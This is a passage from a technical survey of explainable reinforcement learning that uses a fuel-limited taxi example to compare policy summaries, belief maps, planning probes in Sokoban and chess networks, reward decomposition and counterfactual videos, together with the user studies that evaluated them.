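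The importance is therefore 57.6 at the start of a low-tank trip and about 7 at the start of an ordinary one. A two-clip summary of the first moves of the 100 trips would show only the two trips to the station. The onlooker would see the behaviour she was asking about but might conclude that the taxi refuels on every trip.

The selection can also leave out failures. Once the taxi is stuck with an empty tank, every action has the same value, so the importance is zero. A summary may omit the moves that led there too if the agent never learned that they were dangerous. For example, Lin and colleagues' Cart Pole agent had not learned that the left edge was dangerous, so it may have had similar Q-values for pushing left and right there. A summary could then have skipped the states in which the agent was about to fail.

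A large gap does not always indicate an interesting decision either. If the taxi drove along a cliff, every state would count as important because one of the available actions would be disastrous, but nobody would wonder why the taxi stayed on the road.

Veronese and colleagues object that researchers have evaluated such summaries only through user studies. But user studies are hard to avoid if the aim is to find out what people learn from an explanation, and deciding what to ask the participants is the harder problem.

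### Guessing a Ms. Pacman agent's goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people recognize what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, and another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible. The third earned points for every step it survived, while the fourth lost points for every step, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

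One hundred participants each saw situations from the game with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from a list of four. Each participant answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, so each type received 400 answers. If everyone guessed, accuracy would be about 25%, and about five participants would get at least three of the four answers right for a given type. The last column shows how participants rated the explanations, from 1 to 5, for helping them understand the goal.

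| Explanation | Accuracy | Participants with at least 3 of 4 right | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in the agent's training | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

With the videos, participants did best at identifying the agent that ate pills and ghosts (69.3%) and worst at identifying the one that ate dots (40.5%), which they often mistook for the agent that ate pills and ghosts. Much of the success with reward forecasts came from the agent that tried to lose a life. Participants identified it 50.5% of the time because they could recognise it as the only agent with negative rewards. With the forecasts, they identified the other three goals about 30% of the time on average.

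Descriptions of the next action worked well only for the agent whose goal was survival, which participants identified correctly 46.5% of the time. The average for the other agents was about 23%. Participants chose survival in 144 of the 400 answers, more than any other goal, so a general preference for that answer may explain part of the success. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on different parts of the screen from those participants thought mattered for a goal.

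Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their answers about saliency maps, but only 23.9% of those were right. With descriptions of the next action, 28.6% of the "unconfident" answers were right, compared with 20.8% of the "very confident" ones. Accuracy rose with confidence only for the videos, from 31.2% to 60.3%, excluding five "very unconfident" answers. Participants also rated the descriptions of the next action almost as highly as the videos, even though the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers.

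SARFA's maps could be accurate and still have been uninformative in this study, because SARFA is meant to explain a single action and the question was about a long-term goal. The videos had the advantage of showing the agent pursuing its goal. But the study had no group that watched ordinary clips, so it is unclear whether choosing a similar moment from training made any difference.

The study used only one game and no attention checks, and some participants said the explanations or the task confused them. Three of the four explanation methods, all except SARFA, also came from Towers's own earlier work.

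### Measuring what people can do

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation as well as asking whether they like it. They compare several tasks for people who want to find faults in an agent:

| Participant's task | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
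| Predict the next action | Easy to check in any environment | Can be easy to guess, and covers little of a long episode |
| Pick the agent's goal from a list | Easy to measure | Requires a separate agent for each goal |
| Predict the next sub-goal | Suits long episodes | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Find a change that would alter the action | Easy to check | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computing |

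Each task excludes explanations that give away the answer. For example, a test of next-action prediction cannot use an explanation that names the next action. When people work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well the people and the agent perform together and how often they get in each other's way. They also recommend recording how long participants take, although response times are noisy.

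Madumal and colleagues asked participants to predict the agent's next action, as did Zhang, Guo and colleagues. Their results are evidence that explanations can help with that task, but a participant who correctly predicts the taxi's next turn may still not know where it is going.

### Describing only the differences

The onlooker expected the taxi to drive west and saw it drive east. An explanation could skip everything she already expects and describe only the differences. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, define such a contrastive explanation as

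$$e(s) = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } \pi(s) \neq \pi_c(s) \\ \text{"same as the known policy"} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi_c$ is a policy the reader already knows. For the taxi, this could be "It drives as you would expect, except that it goes east when the tank is low". A complete explanation would give the taxi's action in every state.

The researchers compared the two kinds of explanation in a maze. Participants first memorized the policy of a player called Alice, who moves up if her vertical position is below 10, moves down otherwise, and stays put if her way is blocked. They then used decision trees to predict another player's moves. In the contrastive trees, some leaves were labelled "same as Alice". Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones nine or ten. Every tree matched the policy in at least 99% of the tested states,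 so any difference came from the format.

Participants answered significantly faster with complete trees when both trees were large or when the complete tree was smaller. They also found small complete trees easier to use than contrastive trees of either size. When the contrastive tree was smaller, neither kind had a significant advantage. Average accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, with no significant differences between the two kinds.

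Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results apply mainly to people who are comfortable with decision trees. The participants also had to remember a policy they had just learned. An onlooker who compares the taxi's behaviour with her own expectations may have an easier task, but the study did not test that. No tree had more than ten leaves, so contrastive explanations could still be better for a policy whose complete tree has hundreds of nodes. The researchers expect contrastive explanations to compare more favourably as trees grow.

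### What the program needs to record

Surrogate policies and summaries can describe only situations that were recorded. For Pong, VIPER used 80 rounds of ten games each. A policy graph may need many more runs, because the number of possible nodes grows quickly with each added predicate. The ten predicates for Overcooked allow more than 37 million combinations, although most probably never occur. If the agent visits a node only once, the graph gives its action there a probability of 100%, even if the agent would usually do something else.

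The recorded situations also have to resemble those in which people will use the agent. If every recorded trip started with a full tank, a tree would not test the fuel level and would predict that the taxi drives west even when the tank is nearly empty. More trips of the same kind would not correct this. An engineer with a simulator could start some trips with a low tank, but she would first have to suspect that fuel matters.

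The methods need different amounts of access to the agent. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues build their graphs entirely from observed states and actions, so they can study someone else's agent. VIPER has to query the agent for its action in states that the tree reaches, and its weighting requires Q-values or action probabilities. HIGHLIGHTS requires Q-values.

Finally, trees, rules and graphs require a readable description of the state. In Atari Pong, VIPER imitated a network that played from the screen, but the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which a program had extracted from the images. An engineer would need a similar program to build a tree for a taxi that drives by camera. Video clips need no such program, as long as people can recognize what the agent is doing.

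## Recovering what the agent expects to happen

A tree or a set of clips can show what the taxi does, but someone who sees it turn east may want to know what it is driving towards. A natural answer would be that it expects to refuel, turn back and deliver the passenger. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites a psychologist's estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions.

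An agent that has learned only Q-values stores no forecast of future states. Yau and colleagues therefore define what it expects as the future states that contributed to its Q-values during training. They argue that nobody can in general recover those states from an agent after ordinary training.

### Two paths with the same value

Their example is an MDP with three states and no discounting. The agent starts in $s_0$ and takes two actions.

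| State | Action $a_0$ | Action $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | reward 0, go to $s_1$ | reward 0, go to $s_2$ |
| $s_1$ | reward 2, end | reward 1, end |
| $s_2$ | reward 1, end | reward 2, end |

The agent can collect a total reward of 2 by choosing $a_0$ twice or $a_1$ twice. Both first actions have a Q-value of 2, so the start state also has a value of 2. Someone who sees only that value cannot tell which path the agent expects to take. Yau and colleagues conclude from this that no post-hoc method can recover the expected path when an MDP has several optimal policies. They repeat the claim in the paper's closing section without that condition.

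The example supports a narrower claim than the one Yau and colleagues make. An engineer who has the transition function and all the Q-values knows that $a_0$ leads to $s_1$, where the Q-values are 2 for $a_0$ and 1 for $a_1$, so the agent will choose $a_0$ again. In the same way, she can work out that $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ and then to a second $a_1$. She has now found how the expected future states differ between the two actions, which Yau and colleagues say is impossible. She still doesn't know which action the agent will take first, but an onlooker who asks about an action has usually seen it already.

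Following the best actions forward is a post-hoc method, and it works on many agents. There are three situations in which it fails:

- **The engineer has no transition function or simulator.** A model-free agent does not supply one, and she cannot rerun a real city from the same starting point. She could learn a transition model from data, but its errors would then enter the explanation.
- **Several later actions are equally good.** If the taxi first drives west on a low tank, it has fuel for one more move, and nothing it does can lead to a delivery. All its actions then have the same Q-value, which does not show where it will run dry.
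- **The agent's training differed from the environment in which she follows it.** Suppose the company fits the taxi with a larger tank after training, so that a "low" reading now leaves enough fuel for the whole trip. A simulated drive west could end in a delivery, although the low Q-value for driving west comes from trips that ended with an empty tank.

### Keeping the record during training

Yau and colleagues propose to record the expected states while the agent learns. For each state and action, a belief map $\mathbf{H}(s,a)$ holds the expected number of future visits to every state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Each time Q-learning corrects a Q-value, the program also corrects the belief map:

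$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\,\mathbf{H}(s',a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\right), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. It replaces the reward in the Q-learning rule. The belief map does not affect what the agent learns.

A belief map is consistent with the Q-values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward $R$ and adding up the results gives the Q-value:

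$$\sum_{s',a'} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[s',a'] \; R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

Yau and colleagues prove that this holds after every update if all the maps and Q-values start at zero and each state-action pair has a fixed reward. Both sides then start equal, and they stay equal because each update mixes old and new values in the same proportions on both sides.

In the three-state example, suppose the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the agent chooses $a_0$ twice in every episode. The table tracks the Q-value of the first $a_0$ and, from its belief map, the expected number of visits to the second $a_0$, which earns the reward of 2.

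| Point in training | $Q(s_0,a_0)$ | Expected visits to $(s_1,a_0)$ | Visits times reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After two episodes | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| In the long run | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the agent also tries the other path often enough, the belief map for $a_1$ ends up with one visit to $(s_2,a_1)$, which again gives 2. The two first actions have equal Q-values but different maps.

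A map can pass the consistency check and still be wrong. For example, if the second steps in the two maps were swapped, each map would still add up to 2. The maps are reliable because they went through the same updates as the Q-values.

For the taxi on a low tank, the onlooker could find the answer in the belief map for driving west. If the taxi kept driving west on such trips during training, about 17.1 of its 19.1 discounted visits would be to one state, in which its tank is empty and it is one cell short of the passenger. The map would show the empty tank without anyone choosing fuel as a feature, because the fuel level is already part of the state. The embedded self-predictions of Lin and colleagues are forecasts of the same form, but they cover only the features a designer has listed.

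### What a badly trained blackjack player expected

Yau and colleagues tested belief maps in blackjack, where a player can take another card ("hit") or stop, and loses by going over 21. They compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games. They looked at what each agent expected to happen if it hit with cards worth 7 against a dealer's 5.

The belief map of the badly trained agent gave too much weight to going over 21, and the agent stopped taking cards too early. A simulation with the real odds shows how its games would go, but not that its training had made it overestimate the risk of taking cards. An engineer who saw the map would know to collect more varied games.

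A mismatch between the belief map and a simulation does not always indicate a fault. In Cart Pole, the agent received only coarse values for the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. Repeated simulations from the same start always gave the same movements, but the belief map spread over many states because the agent could not distinguish starting points that lead to different futures.

In a standard taxi task without fuel, the maps for the best and second-best actions sometimes showed two routes of equal value, much like the three-state example. The researchers interpreted all these maps themselves and did not test whether other people could.

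### Where belief maps stop working

The consistency proof does not cover neural networks, because their parameters start at random values and so their maps and Q-values do not start at zero. Yau and colleagues found that the maps of deep Q-learning agents still looked sensible, but they warn that such a map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and assign blame wrongly after an accident.

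The maps also grow quickly with the number of states. In Cart Pole, the researchers divided the states into 162 groups, and the network that predicted the belief map had about 60 times as many parameters as the agent's own network, judging by the reported layer sizes. A taxi that drives by camera would need an entry for every possible image. Yau and colleagues suggest using a short list of concepts instead of the full set of states, but someone would again have to choose the concepts.

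Neither belief maps nor reward decomposition is available for an agent that is already trained. An engineer could train a belief map on new trips by the finished agent, but the map would describe those trips, not the experience that produced the Q-values. If she had a complete log of a table-based agent's training, she could rebuild the map exactly by replaying every update in order, but few people are likely to keep such a log.

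### Reading a plan from the network

A neural network may contain a forecast that nobody built into it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for one in a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent solved 97.3% of new levels. Its network has three layers, each of which holds 32 numbers, called activations, for every square of the 8 by 8 board. The network updates these activations three times before each move.

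The researchers guessed that the agent plans with two concepts. For each square, "agent approach direction" is the direction of the agent's next step onto the square, and "box push direction" is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Either is "never" if the event doesn't happen again in the episode. Recordings of complete episodes show what the agent went on to do, so nobody has to label states by hand.

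To find out whether the network represents these concepts, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score,

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

where $g$ contains the activations for one square and $w_k$ the learned weights for that answer, and it picks the answer with the highest score. With 32 activations and five possible answers, the probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to have worked out the plan itself. For comparison, the researchers trained similar probes on the board instead of the activations.

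"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could be highly accurate without finding any plan. The researchers therefore used the F1 score. For each answer, this score combines how often the probe is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows the F1 score for the second layer, averaged over the five answers.

| Concept | Squares the probe sees | F1 from activations | F1 from the board |
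|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach direction | 9 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box push direction | 9 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The single-square comparison is too easy for the activations to win, because the contents of one square are a poor guide to where a box will go. With nine squares, the activations still do much better than the contents. They gain little from the eight extra squares, which suggests that the network stores its forecast for each square in the activations at that square.

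When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows traced a short route, then switched to a longer one when the short route was impossible. For the taxi, a route west that appeared and then vanished would help more in answering "why not west?" than the final plan would. But the drawings are individual examples that the researchers interpreted by eye. For broader evidence, they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, and the decoded plans became more accurate during the wait.

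### Making the agent follow another plan

A probe can find information that the network does not use. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short way. The researchers then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one:

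$$g' = g + w_k$$

The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. Untrained probes with random weights served as a comparison.

| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

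The results with random probes varied widely, but the trained probes did better in every layer. Changing the plan could also help the agent. In another set of 200 levels, the agent failed every level unless it had extra time before its first move, but adding the right directions to its activations let it solve some of them without that time. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, because the researchers predicted a whole route and the agent took it.

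*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar Sokoban agent without relying on probes. The researchers inspected by hand all 96 channels of the agent's network, each of which holds one number per square. They identified 59 "path channels", which are active on squares where the agent or a box will later move in a certain direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that gap exists because there are more path channels, but erasing only 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

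Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. They tested this by changing activations to make the agent take a different next action. For the agent's own movements, this worked 53.2% of the time with path channels and 20.7% with a probe. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error. The argument is therefore convincing for the agent's movements but weak for boxes. Bush and colleagues were also able to change their agent's behavior using probes.

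The study also found parts of a transition model in the network's weights. Some weights extend a planned route by one square in the direction of movement, and others cancel it where it meets a wall. So a model-free agent can learn some rules of its environment in a form that people can locate. A taxi's network might contain similar weights that cancel any route longer than its fuel allows, but finding them could take the same kind of manual work. In this study, that work left 21 of the 96 channels unlabeled.

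Knowing how the network builds its plans can also correct a plausible explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the network extends all routes at about the same speed, and the shorter one connects a box to a target first. The path channels do not represent the length of a route, so the agent is not adding up the small penalty it receives for every step, as one might assume. They used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route.

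### Someone has to guess the concept

Bush and colleagues also tested the guess that the agent stores a list of its next actions, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on all of a layer's activations to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, but did only slightly better than probes trained on the board. A researcher who had started with this guess might have concluded that the agent does not plan.

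A poor result can therefore mean that the network does not represent the concept, or that it represents it in a form the probe cannot read. Bush and colleagues assumed that the agent stores its concepts square by square and that a weighted sum is enough to read them. They expect the first assumption to fail for some agents, such as simulated robots controlled by networks without a spatial layout. They found preliminary evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more common type of network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but it is still unknown whether ordinary agents plan in ordinary environments.

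For the taxi, someone would have to think of a concept such as "will refuel before picking up the passenger". A program could then label recorded trips, so this takes less work than labelling images for a concept bottleneck policy. If nobody thought of refuelling, the probes might still show a route through the station's cell, but not what the taxi will do there.

Probing also requires the network's weights, or at least a way to read its activations and change them while it runs. A customer who can only send inputs to a company's agent and see its actions cannot probe it, but could still build a policy graph.

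### A plan that the agent does not follow

Researchers have also looked for plans in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that learned by playing against itself. Leela normally searches through possible continuations, but its neural network can also choose a move without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. A probe could use the network's activations to predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

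To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the network's run on the original one. Copying the activations for the square where the player's second move would land typically made the correct first move much less likely, for example reducing its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds.

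In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) probed for moves further ahead. The probes could still find some information about the seventh move, counting both players' moves, but their accuracy was low and the results depended heavily on the type of position. The probes also found information about the opponent's replies, although changing the activations for those squares had no clear direct effect on Leela's choice.

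In both chess studies, the probes learned to predict the best continuation of a puzzle, not the moves the network went on to play. Jenner and colleagues included only puzzles that Leela solved, so its first move always agreed with that continuation. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined puzzles in which the two differed. They calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer, and found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles in which a middle layer chose the correct move but the final output was a different move.

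A probe could still read the player's correct second move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. Changing the activations also made the correct first move less likely, as it had in solved puzzles. The plan therefore passed both tests, but the network played a different move. The correct move was often a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. An explanation based on the probe would have described an attack that the network did not carry out.

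Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play in the last layers. When they altered the activations so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But in a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The change therefore does more than recover plans the network had already found, and it may succeed partly because puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves.

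Bush and colleagues' probes are less exposed to this problem because their labels come from what the agent did. If the agent regularly abandoned the decoded plans, the F1 score would fall. To check a single decision, an engineer can compare the first step of the decoded plan with the agent's action. If the plan begins with a drive west and the taxi turns east, the plan is not the reason for the turn.

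## Explanations from the reward function or the transition function alone

A plan decoded from a network can show where the taxi is heading, but not why that destination is good. That depends on what earns a reward and how the environment responds to each action. Methods of environment analysis usually focus on one of these two factors. Some split the reward into parts and compare actions on each one, while others model the transitions and trace what an action leads to.

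### One Q-value for each part of the reward

Many reward functions are sums. When OpenAI trained agents to play the strategy game Dota 2, for example, the reward combined more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. An agent normally receives only the total, so its Q-values cannot show which quantity made an action attractive. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the quantities separate. The designer names a set of parts $C$, and the agent learns one Q-value for each part:

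$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent still takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it prefers action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, the program subtracts the Q-values part by part and draws the differences as a bar chart:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

This version of the taxi's choice uses new invented numbers. A delivery earns 20, each action costs 1, later rewards count in full, and a trip ends when the taxi gets stranded. The gauge is too coarse to show exactly how far the taxi can go. If the taxi refuels first, it always delivers the passenger and takes 12 actions. If it heads straight for her, it takes 7 actions on average but delivers her in only one trip out of five.

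| Reward part | Fuel station first | Passenger first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cost | −12 | −7 | −5 |
| Delivery | +20 | +4 | +16 |
| Total | +8 | −3 | +11 |

With ten or more parts, the chart could overwhelm its readers. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore introduced the minimal sufficient explanation, which Lin and colleagues later used for their feature forecasts. It is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages $d$:

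$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|, \qquad \text{MSX}^{+} = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

If several sets are equally small, the program picks the one with the largest sum. A second set, $\text{MSX}^{-}$, contains the disadvantages that make every advantage in $\text{MSX}^{+}$ necessary. To find it, the program leaves out the smallest advantage in $\text{MSX}^{+}$ and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the remaining advantages.

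For the taxi, the gain in delivery reward alone outweighs the extra step penalty, by 16 to 5. The explanation is therefore "more delivery reward", with the step penalty as the only drawback. This is true, but it leaves out fuel, which is not part of the reward.

A different reward function could bring fuel into the explanation without changing the taxi's behaviour. Suppose the company fines the taxi 10 each time it gets stranded, which happens in four out of five trips if it goes to the passenger first. The chart then has a third bar, showing an advantage of 8 for the station. The minimal explanation is still "delivery", because its advantage of 16 is larger. With a fine of 25, the new bar rises to 20 and the explanation becomes "fewer fines for getting stranded". The taxi drives to the station under either fine, just as it does without one.

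Reward decomposition is more useful for designers who want to check how their reward works. In Lunar Lander, where an agent lands a small spacecraft, the reward includes a penalty for crashing and several shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the agent's decisions near the landing pad to depend mainly on avoiding a crash. Instead, the minimal explanation consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and for distance to the pad, and they found the same pattern at most other decisions. Designers would want to know this because they care about the shaping rewards only as a way to teach a safe landing.

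### Parts that describe a different agent

The bars always add up to the agent's preference, but each part should also predict the reward that the agent will actually receive. Whether it does depends on the training rule. After every step, the program moves the Q-value of part $c$ towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')$$

where $r_c$ is the part's share of the reward just received, and $a'$ is the action the rule assumes the agent will take next. An older method called the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), which its inventors designed to speed up learning, assumes the action that is best for part $c$ alone. Each part then describes an imaginary agent trained on that part of the reward and nothing else.

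An imaginary taxi trained only to save steps would drive past the station, because running out of fuel ends the trip. With HRA, the step-cost part might therefore predict about −7 for going to the station first, instead of −12. The real taxi would still make the right choice, but the chart would show no added step cost for its detour.

Juozapaitis and colleagues instead assume the action with the highest total over all the parts. They prove that every part then converges to its correct value under the best policy, if the agent stores its values in a table and meets the usual conditions for Q-learning. They have no such proof for neural networks, but in a small grid world where they could calculate the correct values, the networks trained with their rule came very close to them.

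HRA's values in the grid world were very inaccurate. The agent stopped in the cell below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the gold component predicted that the agent could still collect gold elsewhere if the episode continued. An agent trained only on gold would have gone back for it, but the HRA agent never did.

The separate values can also reveal training faults that would be hard to see in a single combined value. In Lunar Lander, HRA predicted large positive totals for parts of the reward that can only be negative, such as the penalty for high speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the optimization algorithm had produced small positive values early in training, which later updates could amplify.

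### Do the bars help people?

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reward bars help people recognize an agent's priorities. In one study, with 127 participants after screening, the agents were cars on a motorway, and they earned rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. The other study, with 159 participants after screening, used Ms. Pacman agents with different preferences for pills and ghosts.

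Each study had four groups. Two saw important states selected by HIGHLIGHTS, and two saw states picked at random from the agent's runs. For each kind of selection, one group watched short videos and the other saw still images with reward bars. Participants then compared pairs of rewards and decided which one the agent prioritized, or whether the agent was indifferent between them.

In both studies, the groups with reward bars gave significantly more correct answers than the groups with videos. HIGHLIGHTS helped significantly only in Ms. Pacman, and only without the bars. Adding it to the bars may still have helped when an agent's preferences were close together. For a car that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of answers were correct with both and 44% with the bars alone, but the margins of error overlap.

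These studies show that people can read the bars, but the task made the bars look especially useful. Participants had to judge which reward mattered more to the agent, which is almost exactly what the bars display. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. For Ms. Pacman, they also derived the correct answers from the agents' Q-values and actions, so the answers and the bars came partly from the same numbers.

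Septon and colleagues also trained their agents with HRA. The agent chooses each action by the sum of the parts, so the bars correctly show what decided it, but they may not match the rewards that follow. Participants in the Ms. Pacman study were told that the agent predicts its future total score, but HRA's parts do not reliably predict this.

### Showing what the other action would lead to

A video of the taxi driving west and stopping on an empty road might help the onlooker more than a bar chart. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) describes COViz, short for "counterfactual outcome visualization", a program that produces such videos. It makes the agent take its second-best action for one step in a simulator, then lets it follow its own policy for several more steps. The video shows this alternative next to what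 the agent did.

The program can also select the states worth showing. It calculates the importance of a state $s_i$ from the values of the two states reached after $k$ further steps:

$$I(s_i) = \left| V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k}) \right|$$

Here $p$ marks the path the agent chose and $q$ the alternative. In the researchers' studies, $k$ was 7.

If west were the taxi's second-best action, the onlooker would see it run out of fuel and could probably guess why. But the second-best action might be north, which she never asked about. Forcing only one step may also change too little. If the taxi had slightly more fuel, it would turn round at once and still reach the station. Amitai and colleagues had this problem with the motorway cars, which often returned to their original course. They suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead, or letting users choose the action.

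They tested COViz with the motorway cars and questions similar to those of Septon and colleagues. In the first study, they analysed answers from 115 of the 147 people recruited, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation. In the second, they analysed answers from 49 of 50 people, who saw every kind except the plain summary. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | First study | Second study |
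|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with reward bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies, while the two single methods did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues describe both single methods as better than guessing. This can only be right if participants had a third answer, such as "no preference", because guessing between two answers would be correct about 50% of the time.

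The gain from the combination may not come entirely from the videos. According to the description of the materials, the group with reward bars alone saw the bars for the agent's chosen action, while the combined group also saw the bars for the alternative. The extra bars might have helped without any video. In the second study, but not the first, practice could also explain part of the result, because the combination always came last.

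In the second study, the combination helped participants most, but 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked COViz first. Satisfaction and confidence did not differ significantly between the explanations in either study, although in the first, the group with the fewest correct answers gave the highest average satisfaction rating.

An earlier study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people. According to a summary by Amitai and colleagues, only the two together improved participants' understanding significantly over the control group.

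### Rewards without named parts

Reward decomposition needs an agent trained with the split and a known reward function whose parts mean something to the reader. Some tasks have only one reward, which the agent receives at the end. A chess program, for example, may receive a reward of 1 for a win and nothing for any move before it. Because this reward has only one part, every move gets the same explanation, "a better chance of winning", instead of a more specific one such as "more delivery reward". Belief maps do not have this problem, because they separate the future by states instead of by kinds of reward. A program can also search for its own way to split a reward, but someone then has to work out what each part means.

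In other tasks, nobody writes the reward function. The taxi company could ask passengers to rate their trips, train a network to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. This network produces a single number with no named parts. If passengers rated speed and comfort separately, the company could train a network for each and decompose the reward. But people tend to be comfortable on short trips, so the comfort network could have learned to reward short trips in general, and the bar chart would still label that reward "comfort".

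### Learning the causal graph from experience

The fact that a taxi cannot move without fuel belongs to the transition function. Madumal and colleagues relied on a person to draw such facts as a causal graph. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing instead have a program learn the graph from the agent's experience. The method has four steps:

1. While the agent acts, the program records each state, action and next state as lists of named variables.
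2. It tests which current variables influence which variables at the next step, and draws an arrow for each influence it finds.
3. It trains a network for each next-step variable to predict it from the variables with arrows pointing to it. The network also calculates how much each of these variables matters for a given action.
4. To explain an action, it simulates the next few steps with the agent's policy and highlights every path that leads from the action to a reward.

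The test in step 2 draws an arrow from the current variable $u_i$ to the next-step variable $v_j$ if

$$u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

where $u_{-i}$ stands for all the other current variables, including the action. The formula means that $u_i$ still provides information about $v_j$ when the others are already known. For the taxi, the program would check whether the fuel level helps to predict the next location once it knows the current location and the action. If the records include moves that failed on an empty tank, it does.

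In one example, a StarCraft II agent has 15 minutes to train as many marines as possible. The full explanation for building supply depots is that they make barracks possible, and barracks produce marines. Shortening this explanation with the rule from Madumal's group removes the barracks and leaves only the prediction that the number of marines will rise from 0 to 6 in four steps.

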